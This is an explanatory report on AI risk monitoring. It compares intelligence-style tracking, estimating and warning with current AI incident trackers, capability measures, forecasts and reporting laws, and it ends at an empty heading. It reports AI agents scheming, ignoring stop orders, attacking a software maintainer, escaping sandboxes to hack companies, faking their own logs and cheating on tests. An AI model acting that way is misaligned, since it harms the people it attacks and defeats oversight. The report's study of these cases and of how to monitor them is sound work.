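# Should AI risk monitoring separate day-to-day tracking, estimates and urgent warnings?

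## What tracking, estimating and warning mean

Intelligence services do three different jobs for their governments. They report what is happening from day to day, estimate what is unknown or still to come, and warn when a serious danger may be approaching and somebody still has time to act. The people who watch frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, do versions of the same jobs, though they seldom use these names. Some work in labs, the companies that develop the models. Some work in safety institutes, government bodies that test them, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are independent forecasters. Whether they keep the three jobs apart affects how much proof they need before sharing a worrying test result outside their organization, and who receives it.

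### One finding, written up three ways

Suppose that a safety institute tests a new model three weeks before the lab plans to release it. (The model, the test and all the numbers here are invented.) The testers give Model K a copy of a company's computer network, with nobody defending it, and tell it to take control of every machine. It succeeds in four runs out of ten without human help, where the best earlier model failed every time. A tracker, which is a running record of such results, would carry an entry like this:

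> 9 March: A pre-release version of Model K fully took over a simulated company network of 32 machines, with no active defenders, in 4 of 10 runs. The previous best result was 0 of 10.

An estimator with the same test log, and some knowledge of criminals and of network defence, might write:

> Criminals will probably (60 to 70%) use a model this capable to break into a defended company within a year of its release. An attack that shuts down a hospital in the first three months is unlikely (about 5%). We have low confidence in both figures because we have only ten test runs against an undefended network.

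The warning goes to one person:

> To the National Cyber Director: A lab will release Model K on 30 March. We think there is about a one in twenty chance that criminals will use it to shut down a hospital before July. You can ask the lab to hold the release. You can also tell hospitals to close the weaknesses that the model exploited. That will take them two weeks, so they would have to start by 16 March. Please confirm today that you have read this.

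All three texts are based on the same ten runs, and they agree with one another. The tracker entry makes no predictions, so it could be wrong only if the record contained an error. The estimate took the most thought. It covers the hospital in a single sentence, as the less likely event, and a reader who wanted to know what will probably happen would skip it. The warning focuses entirely on that event and adds what the recipient can do and by when.

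Tracking is the day-to-day reporting of what has happened and what testers have measured. Intelligence services call it current intelligence. An estimate is a reasoned judgement about what is unknown or still to come, with a statement of how uncertain that judgement is. A warning is a message to someone who can act that a serious danger may be coming. It has to arrive in time for action, and often goes out before the danger is the most likely outcome. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) quotes a memo in which Robert Gates, who ran the CIA in the early 1990s, wrote that to warn is "to sound an alarm, to give notice". Gates considered this a different function from informing policymakers or deepening their understanding of an issue.

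| | Tracking | Estimate | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What has happened? | What is probably true or coming, and how sure are we? | What might do serious harm, and who must act by when? |
| Time allowed | Hours or days, on a schedule | Weeks or months | Whatever the recipient's deadline leaves |
| Evidence required | A checked observation | All the evidence, weighed, with the gaps stated | Enough to make a serious danger credible |
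| Recipient | Anyone who follows the subject | People making plans | A person with the power to act |
| Error tolerated | Missing what the facts add up to | Being wrong in a single case, if the odds hold up over many | Some false alarms, for the sake of fewer missed dangers |

The row on evidence is the easiest to misread. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote *Warning Intelligence* (1987) after thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, thought that if analysts in early December 1941 had put the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. Some dangers are so bad that a low probability is reason enough to act. But Grabo rejected the idea that warning analysts should assume the worst case. An office that always did so would soon lose all credibility, so analysts still have to give a reasoned judgement, even when the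 event is less likely.

The deadline in the table sets when a warning must arrive, not how long the work behind it takes. Grabo found that the best warnings more often came from patiently reviewing weeks or months of material than from the latest reports, because most crises show early signs long before they become acute. She also put unusual weight on the decision-maker, who must be warned, know he has been warned, and trust the people warning him enough to act. The invented letter therefore ends by asking for a reply, which trackers and estimates don't need.

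In practice, tracking, estimating and warning overlap. Grabo observed that current intelligence reports and briefings normally contain most of the information relevant to a warning, especially in a developing crisis, and that agencies hardly ever issue a single clear alarm. A leader usually gets a series of reports and judgements that become more pointed as the signs accumulate.

### Kent's scheme and the American products

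The division between reporting and estimating owes much to Sherman Kent, an analyst in the wartime Office of Strategic Services and later at the CIA. Davis (1992), in *Analysis and Policy*, called Kent's 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, probably the most influential ever written on US intelligence analysis. *The Content of Intelligence*, a declassified CIA paper whose chapter titles match the book's, lays out the book's scheme of three elements. The "basic descriptive" element is an encyclopedia of other countries, down to the depth of water beside a dock. The "current reportorial" element updates the encyclopedia by tracking changes such as who is rising in a foreign army or what a rival's factories have started to make. The "speculative-evaluative" element concerns what another state could do and probably will do.

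Kent's three categories of knowledge do not include warning. He treats avoiding surprise as a reason for wanting knowledge about the future, which makes warning look like part of good estimating when the news is bad. His scheme leaves warning out because it sorts knowledge by content, into what is settled, what is changing and what is still to come, whereas a warning is distinguished by who it is for and when they need it. Later writers have not settled whether warning is a separate category. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found that US military doctrine listed warning as a separate product alongside current intelligence, while the 2019 National Intelligence Strategy folded it into other missions.

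Each function acquired a product. The tracking product is the President's Daily Brief, a morning digest that the CIA began compiling in the 1960s, though it has always included some analysis. The estimating product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement by the intelligence agencies. Kent influenced it more than anyone, since he headed the Office of National Estimates for over fifteen years. The Kent School, the CIA's training school for analysts, describes the estimates from those years as the "Cadillac" of the trade.

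The warning notice came last, after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Officials concluded that the agencies had seen and reported the signs of an Arab attack on Israel but had never told decision-makers plainly that war was close. *National Intelligence Warning*, an article written inside the National Security Agency, recounts that in August 1974 the Director of Central Intelligence, who then led the CIA and all the other intelligence agencies, proposed an "Alert Memorandum" whose only purpose was to tell policymakers early about a dangerous situation. Its drafters aimed to warn rather than predict. The agencies issued about 24 of these memoranda in two years, stopped for more than two years around a change of administration, and resumed in November 1978. The Director's *Strategic Warning* (1975) also created "strategic warning notices", which went to the Director for the President and the National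 Security Council. When time was short, the official in charge could send one straight to the President.

The bodies that produced warnings were repeatedly reorganised. By Grabo's account, the agencies set up an interagency Watch Committee within weeks of North Korea's surprise attack on the South in June 1950, and for most of the next 25 years a full-time staff with no other task supported it. *Establishment of Strategic Warning Staff* records that a Special Assistant and a small Strategic Warning Staff replaced the committee and its National Indications Center in 1975. (One later memo puts the staff's founding in 1974, but the directive that created it took effect on 3 March 1975.) The National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a single official answerable for warning across the agencies, came next. Weinbaum and colleagues date the post to 1979. The CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning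 Staff* (1981) gives October 1978, which is the better date, because the officer was already at work that autumn and the directive of May 1979 set out the powers of an existing post. A July 1980 memo by the Director of Central Intelligence, *The Strategic Warning Staff* (1980), opens with the judgement that the staff under this officer "is floundering", and six months later the deputy warning officer proposed to absorb it into his superior's office. The staff had concentrated on the Soviet Union and China, while 24 of the 31 Alert Memoranda since the post began concerned other places. The post survived until 2011, when intelligence leaders abolished it and made warning the duty of all analysts. The CIA's analysts had long worked under that doctrine, which Davis quotes as "every analyst is a warning analyst".

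### Strategic and tactical warning, indicators and indications

Strategic warning concerns a growing danger that calls for a policy decision, while tactical warning is notice of an event that is imminent or already under way. Grabo distinguished them by what the recipient could still do. A tactical warning leaves a commander almost no time to move forces and a president no time to choose a policy. The Director of Central Intelligence's *National Intelligence Warning* (1979) defined tactical warning more narrowly, as beginning only once an enemy had launched an attack. Davis (2002) used "tactical" for any warning about when, where and how a particular incident would occur, and reserved "strategic" for warning of a change in the level or character of a threat that should make officials rethink how ready they are. Proctor found the usage so contradictory that he recommended dropping both words.

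The distinction between strategic and tactical warnings is worth keeping for AI, because the two need different readers. The letter about Model K is strategic because the official has three weeks and more than one thing to try. If a hospital's engineers found an AI agent inside their systems tonight, their call would be tactical, and useful only to someone who could cut the agent off within the hour. Grabo pointed out that people who have had no strategic warning may ignore or misread a tactical one.

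An indicator is a sign that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared. The practice grew out of the Berlin blockade and other Cold War scares of the late 1940s, when analysts began listing what a state would probably do before going to war, such as mobilising reserves or requisitioning transport for the army. A safety institute could likewise have listed "a model takes over a network of thirty machines without human help" as an indicator long before Model K existed, and the log of 9 March would then be an indication. Grabo stressed that an indication is only a symptom, a guide to what may occur.

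Proctor reports broad agreement that a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is hard to achieve for AI. Tanks massing on a border have few innocent explanations, but a model that can break into networks is also useful to a company testing its own defences, so finding that ability fits a harmless future as well as a dangerous one.

### Four degrees of separation

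Separating warning from tracking and estimating can mean different things. The mildest version separates only the **product**. The same analysts do all the work under the same rules, but they use a distinct form for alarms. The Alert Memorandum began this way, and the Director recommended it to the agencies, saying it would need no new machinery, staff or money. A safety institute could do the same by adopting a one-page warning letter.

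A further step is to separate the **standard of evidence**, so that analysts can send a warning on less proof, or with fewer signatures, than an estimate requires. The 1979 directive did this for clearance by freeing agencies from any duty to consult one another when a warning could not wait. An AI monitor could do it by fixing an alert threshold in advance, which is the level of evidence or probability at which it sends a warning. With a threshold of 3% for attacks on hospitals, the letter about Model K would go out even though analysts estimate that such an attack is unlikely.

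Separation by **staff** means having a warning unit, a few people whose only task is to look for possible dangers and report them. The size of the unit is a choice. In February 1979 the new warning officer gave the Director six options, ranging from a staff of 20 professionals and 8 clerks that would issue a daily warning report to giving strategic warning no special attention. The Director chose to move three of the existing posts into the warning officer's office, but two years later nobody had carried out the transfer.

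The furthest step is to give the job of warning to a different **organisation** from the one that tracks and estimates. The Pentagon's systems for detecting an attack in progress were separate in this way, because the 1979 directive left them under military command and outside the national warning system. For AI, this could mean that a body outside the labs decides when a lab's test result warrants an alarm.

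A monitor need not take these steps in order. It can lower the standard of evidence for warnings without hiring anyone. It can also hire a warning unit but hold it to the estimators' standard of proof, which makes the unit in effect a second estimating office. Advocates of a dedicated unit need at least separate staff. Those who would leave warning to the trackers and estimators can still accept a separate product and a lower standard of evidence, so the disagreement between the two camps begins at the third degree, separate staff.

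## How AI incidents and capabilities are tracked and forecast today

Monitoring of frontier AI developed without an overall plan, around whatever data each group could get, mainly news stories, social media posts and test results. Governments contribute little. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Any estimate of how often AI goes wrong has to start from three public trackers, all of which depend on someone else noticing an incident and writing about it.

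### Trackers that read the news

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes reports from the public. Most of these reports are news stories, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database in October 2025. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618.

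How soon an incident is added to the database depends largely on what the editors are working on. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. One is the reported failure of Google's phone alerts to warn millions of people of the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton came across reports of fake videos about its election and decided to work backwards through the local press. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covered 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025. The total nine months later was almost half as high again, but Atherton tells readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Several cases involving AI agents missed the July cutoff. That month, it came to light that internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from testing and hacked other companies,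 as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts.

The OECD, the intergovernmental body for richer economies, uses software to do the work that editors do at AIID. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and about 1,000 of those events relate to AI. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then repeat this process on the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common label. The process runs every day on events between one and four days old, which makes the monitor much faster than AIID.

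The OECD's monitor is fast, but it does not check whether the articles are true, and an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to be entered as a separate event. The size of its output is also uncertain, since the methodology gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of incidents and hazards a day. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

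Neither tracker can record incidents that no journalist has written about. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) thought in *Message Incoming* that the incidents in the media were probably a small fraction of the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Press interest also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public excitement about AI increases the number of reports in AIID, while familiarity makes each routine failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests, but only as a suspicion, that the second effect is much stronger.

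The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify AIID's reports under five schemes. This makes the reports easier to search but adds no incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the coverage into 14 themes and tracks each one's share. This more modest approach suits the data because it openly measures press attention.

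### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, gathers users' own accounts of incidents rather than journalists' reports. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, searches the social network X for posts in which people show an AI system misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first results. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer does not share. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may meet only one half of that definition, as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop.

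The study's search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and returned 3,391,950 posts. Each mentioned AI, included a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and carried either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, removed 94.6% of them. The study's summary calls the remaining 183,420 posts transcripts, but at this stage they were only reports that might not be credible. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the posts and their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9.

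A claim with no evidence scores 2. Unusual behaviour with a plausible innocent explanation scores 4. The lowest score that counts as an incident is 5, which requires a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks more like disobedience or concealment than an ordinary mistake, though the evidence may be partial and the behaviour minor. A 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious misbehaviour that is both strategic and covert.

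Of the 183,420 posts, 895 scored 5 or more. The researchers merged posts that described the same event, which left 698 incidents. This total depends heavily on the cutoff, because 516 of the incidents scored exactly 5. If the researchers had required at least 6, they would have reported 182. No incident scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him.

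To test whether a language model could be trusted with the scoring, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but the test was small and the researchers had picked the posts themselves.

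The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues read this as a possible sign that scheming-related behaviour was becoming more common. They also list other explanations, including wider use of agents and people becoming more willing to post good evidence. Several new coding agents and agent frameworks came out during those five months.

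The Observatory draws on posts from X, whose users are disproportionately technology professionals, and confidentiality rules prevent many developers from posting. Screenshots can also be faked. The hardest problem is telling scheming from incompetence, because an agent that deletes a database may be working around its instructions or may have misread them. Most of the harm in the study was small or reversible, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the more severe cases could be failures of competence. Still, the method finds incidents that the news misses. AIID held only a small fraction of the incidents in the study.

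The News International reported on 29 August that the Observatory had logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double the June figure (*AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026). Eastern Eye put the total for the year so far at more than 1,600, most of them from software developers (*AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions*, 2026). The Observatory's earlier study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If it counted the same way throughout, cases fell by about half between then and June, and returned to roughly their earlier level in July.

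Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that software could pick up a post within minutes, which would matter in an emergency, but the public learned of the July total four weeks after the month ended.

The OECD monitor then recorded press coverage of the July count as a new AI incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. An automatically generated note gave injury to people through cyberattacks as the reason for the label. Adding the two trackers together would count those 300 cases twice, once on the Observatory's list and again as a single event on the OECD's.

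### Why a count cannot give a rate

The number of incidents on a tracker depends on three quantities:

> reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

The Observatory counts incidents reported on X, but not how many tasks people give to agents. Its 4.9-fold rise would look the same whether agents had become 4.9 times as likely to misbehave on a given task or people had given them 4.9 times as many tasks and nothing else had changed. Posts about the subject rose more slowly, which makes it less likely that X users had simply become more talkative. That comparison is much weaker evidence about use, because the posts that score well tend to involve agents that can delete files or publish code, and use of those agents may have grown much faster than use of AI in general. To tell whether agents became more likely to misbehave, the researchers would need to know how many times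 a model could have schemed and did not. Their method cannot provide that figure, and the labs' own monitoring data would be the obvious place to look for it.

California's records on self-driving cars show how badly a count of incidents can mislead. Companies testing there must report every collision within ten days and the miles their cars have driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with AIID's entries for 2019 to early 2025. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match. AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. When the researchers used each series to classify how far the risk had developed,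 the two classifications agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

Although the total number of AIID reports was not informative, the individual reports were useful to a reader who knew the industry. From them, the researchers could identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the start of its rival Cruise's service in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in late 2023. Those events changed how many driverless cars were on the road, and so how many collisions to expect.

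In a worked example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024, and that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025 they estimated 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. A government that looked only at the number of bad responses might conclude that safeguards were failing when they were improving, although more people were coming to harm.

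These numbers are rough because they rest largely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers applied to every other chatbot. The researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling. AIID would have been less reliable. Its entries implied two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because a couple of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users or chatbots.

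### What models can do under test

Capability trackers avoid this difficulty because the tester decides how many times to run the test. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the American research organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR first pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks. As a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, the people earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

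> probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *b* is how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*. In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models, and models have improved a good deal since then. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the curve has almost no failures to fit, and *h* becomes a guess about tasks outside the test set. *h* is therefore most uncertain for the most capable models, the ones a safety institute would most want to know about.

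The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability level for each model and a difficulty level for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain the scores. A model scores well on a benchmark when its ability is well above the difficulty. This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and keep the index going when easy benchmarks are retired. But the index's points have no meaning outside its own scale, and a new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which in turn changes the scores of models already listed. An index of this kind shows how fast models are improving in general, but it cannot show that a model has gained a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

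Test reports from safety institutes come closer to addressing that sort of question. Each covers particular dangers in a particular model, sometimes before its release, and gives the number of successful runs. The entry on Model K in the previous section has this form, though its numbers are invented. The reports have no fixed timetable because they depend on which models the labs share and when. The institutes also withhold some details that would help an attacker.

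Gray Swan, a security startup, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. Among other things, it measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios, and the results differ widely between models. Unlike incident trackers, it provides true rates, but only for Gray Swan's scenarios. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts can use these rates to choose a safer model, but not to estimate how many times a year the agent will cheat. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which was one of CLTR's reasons for turning to X.

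### Estimates of what is coming

The most ambitious public estimate is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries. It reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the safeguards work. It expresses uncertainty mainly in words, by describing how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. Because the field changes quickly, Bengio's team also issues shorter updates between the yearly editions, including two in October and November 2025.

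US law requires the intelligence agencies to publish their estimate once a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) mainly covers the coming year and uses information available up to 14 March. It has about one page on AI, alongside sections on topics such as terrorism, homeland defence and quantum computing. The foreword predicts that AI and quantum computing will have "a significant impact on national security" but gives no probability. Because of the March cutoff, the assessment could not cover July's agent incidents, and the next regular edition is not due until 2027.

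Forecasting panels give numerical estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks several hundred AI researchers, economists and other specialists for probabilities or ranges about once a month. It publishes the median and the spread of their answers, so readers can see when the experts disagree widely. Prediction platforms update their estimates continuously. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a running probability. On a market such as Polymarket, the price of a contract that pays one dollar if an event occurs serves as a probability estimate.

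All of these forecasting methods need a question that somebody has thought to ask and a judge can later settle. "Will a model score above 90% on this benchmark by June?" works well, but "Will an AI agent do serious damage in a way we haven't anticipated?" does not, so a danger nobody has named gets no forecast. Markets are particularly weak at estimating small probabilities, because few people will tie up their money for a year to correct a price of 4% that should be 1%, even though that difference may be the one that matters for a warning.

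### Which outputs do which job

Sorted by function, the public outputs look like this:

| Output | Function | How often | How it states uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Tracking | Continuously, with periodic roundups | Words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" |
| OECD monitor | Tracking, with estimates of plausible harm | Daily | A general disclaimer |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Tracking | Monthly totals | A score from 0 to 9 for the evidence |
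| METR time horizons and Epoch AI's index | Tracking | As models come out | Statistical ranges |
| Safety institute test reports | Tracking, sometimes with an estimate of risk | Irregularly | Successes out of a stated number of runs |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Tracking | New in December 2026 | Percentage of runs |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Estimate | Yearly, with updates | Words on the strength of evidence and on disagreement |
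| ODNI threat assessment | Estimate, with claims to all three functions | Yearly | Words |
| Expert panels and prediction platforms | Estimate | Monthly or continuously | Probabilities |

Most of the entries in the table are trackers, but several also make estimates. The OECD monitor does so by design, since a hazard is a judgement about harm that has not happened. It also records other people's warnings as events. When Anthropic cautioned that its own AI could pose existential risks, the monitor logged the statement as a hazard. Readers therefore cannot tell from the monitor's totals how many hazards are near misses and how many are expressions of concern.

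With AIID, the drift happens in the commentary. Abraham and colleagues describe an early 2026 post on the database's blog that called deepfake fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story with a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study". The post was an editor's interpretation of a collection of news stories, but the newspaper presented it as a research finding.

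METR combines the two jobs more deliberately, with the same people measuring a capability and then judging how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how its work on measuring models grew into risk assessments, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. METR put the measurement and the judgement for that model in one report, so a reader who trusts the first but doubts the second has to separate them.

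The ODNI makes the broadest claim, describing its threat assessment as part of a commitment to "monitoring, evaluating, and warning of threats". In practice the document is an estimate. It is addressed to Congress and the American people in general, and because it is published yearly, it can give little warning of threats that develop in less than a year.

The table has no row for warnings because none of these outputs assigns a named person an action and a deadline. The closest is a scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It ties indicators, such as a model evading attempts to shut it down, to warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the indicators have appeared only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. The Institute applied this framework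 to the events of summer 2026 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, beginning with the OpenAI models that got inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scale is meant for policymakers and researchers, and no official has to act when the level rises.

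## How an urgent AI warning can be raised today

Legislators, officials and labs have set up a few channels for warning a particular recipient about a dangerous AI model. They differ mainly in what the sender has to know first. Some can be used only after something has gone wrong, while for others a well-founded suspicion is enough.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the sender needs | Recipient | Time limit |
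|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident report | The lab | Harm that has happened, and at least a suspicion that the model contributed | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, for labs that signed the EU's code |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk | EU AI Office | None for the panel; two weeks for the Office to respond |
| US state incident report | The lab or a member of the public | An incident, usually one with deaths, injuries or enormous damage | A state office | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
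| Whistleblower report (California) | Lab staff who work on serious risks | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger | Attorney General or a federal authority | None |
| US vulnerability clearinghouse | AI companies and infrastructure operators | A flaw in software | A group led by the Treasury | None |
| Lab alert threshold | The lab's own testers | A test result | The lab's managers | Before the model reaches the dangerous level |
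| Five Eyes statement | Heads of cyber agencies | Their own judgement | Business leaders in general | None |

### Reports that follow an incident

The EU's AI Act requires labs to report serious incidents to the AI Office if their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. An incident is serious if an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

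The Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines. A lab that has signed it must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The lab must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, but the harm must already have happened.

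The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but three states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and its duty to report is the only one of the three now in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as bringing it into line with California's law. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

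California's law, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, gives a lab 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the lab determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same deadline and the same test of reasonable belief. In all three states, a lab that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

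Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasted New York's standard with California's, under which an incident must definitely have taken place. The difference matters in the first days after a breach, when a lab's engineers may have strong evidence but no firm conclusion. But a report under New York's standard is still not a warning, because the lab must reasonably believe that an incident *has occurred*. None of the three states requires a lab to report an incident it believes will occur next month.

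The states share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event. Three require harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a person is hurt or killed; the lab loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed; or a "catastrophic risk" materializes. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which can occur without harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab that catches its model doing this must report it, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to elicit it.

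These definitions set a high bar. Suppose criminals used the invented Model K to shut down a hospital and three patients died. The lab would probably have nothing to report, because the death toll is far below 50 and the criminals, not the model, were in control. The duties also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that only the largest training runs reach that figure and that models trained with fewer operations may eventually match today's best.

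California's law had its first prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A state Office of Emergency Services official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

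KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the incident fell outside the law. The law requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is doubtful. The exclusion applies only to the fourth part of the law's definition of a reportable incident and covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which a lawyer could argue was reportable deception. But the lab, which has an obvious interest in the answer, makes that judgement first.

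A state office that receives a report can do little with it. New York's office must review the report and may pass it to other agencies, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report. The act's reporting rules don't let the office delay a release or order a fix. Members of the public, including forecasters and outside researchers, can also file reports, but officials in New York and Illinois don't have to read them. The reports stay out of public records. CalMatters (2025) explains that in California, legislators and the governor can see them, sometimes with parts blacked out.

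Two provisions cover risks before an incident occurs. Under one, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office, quotes the California version, and the New York and Illinois versions are nearly identical. Because these estimates arrive on a schedule, a danger that a lab identifies the day after filing could wait three months for the next summary.

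The other is protection for whistleblowers, which the Governor of California (2025) listed among the law's main features when he signed it. It applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, they can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, and their employer may not punish them for it. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a channel for warnings, but it depends on an individual employee being willing to report their employer to the government.

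### The EU's qualified alert

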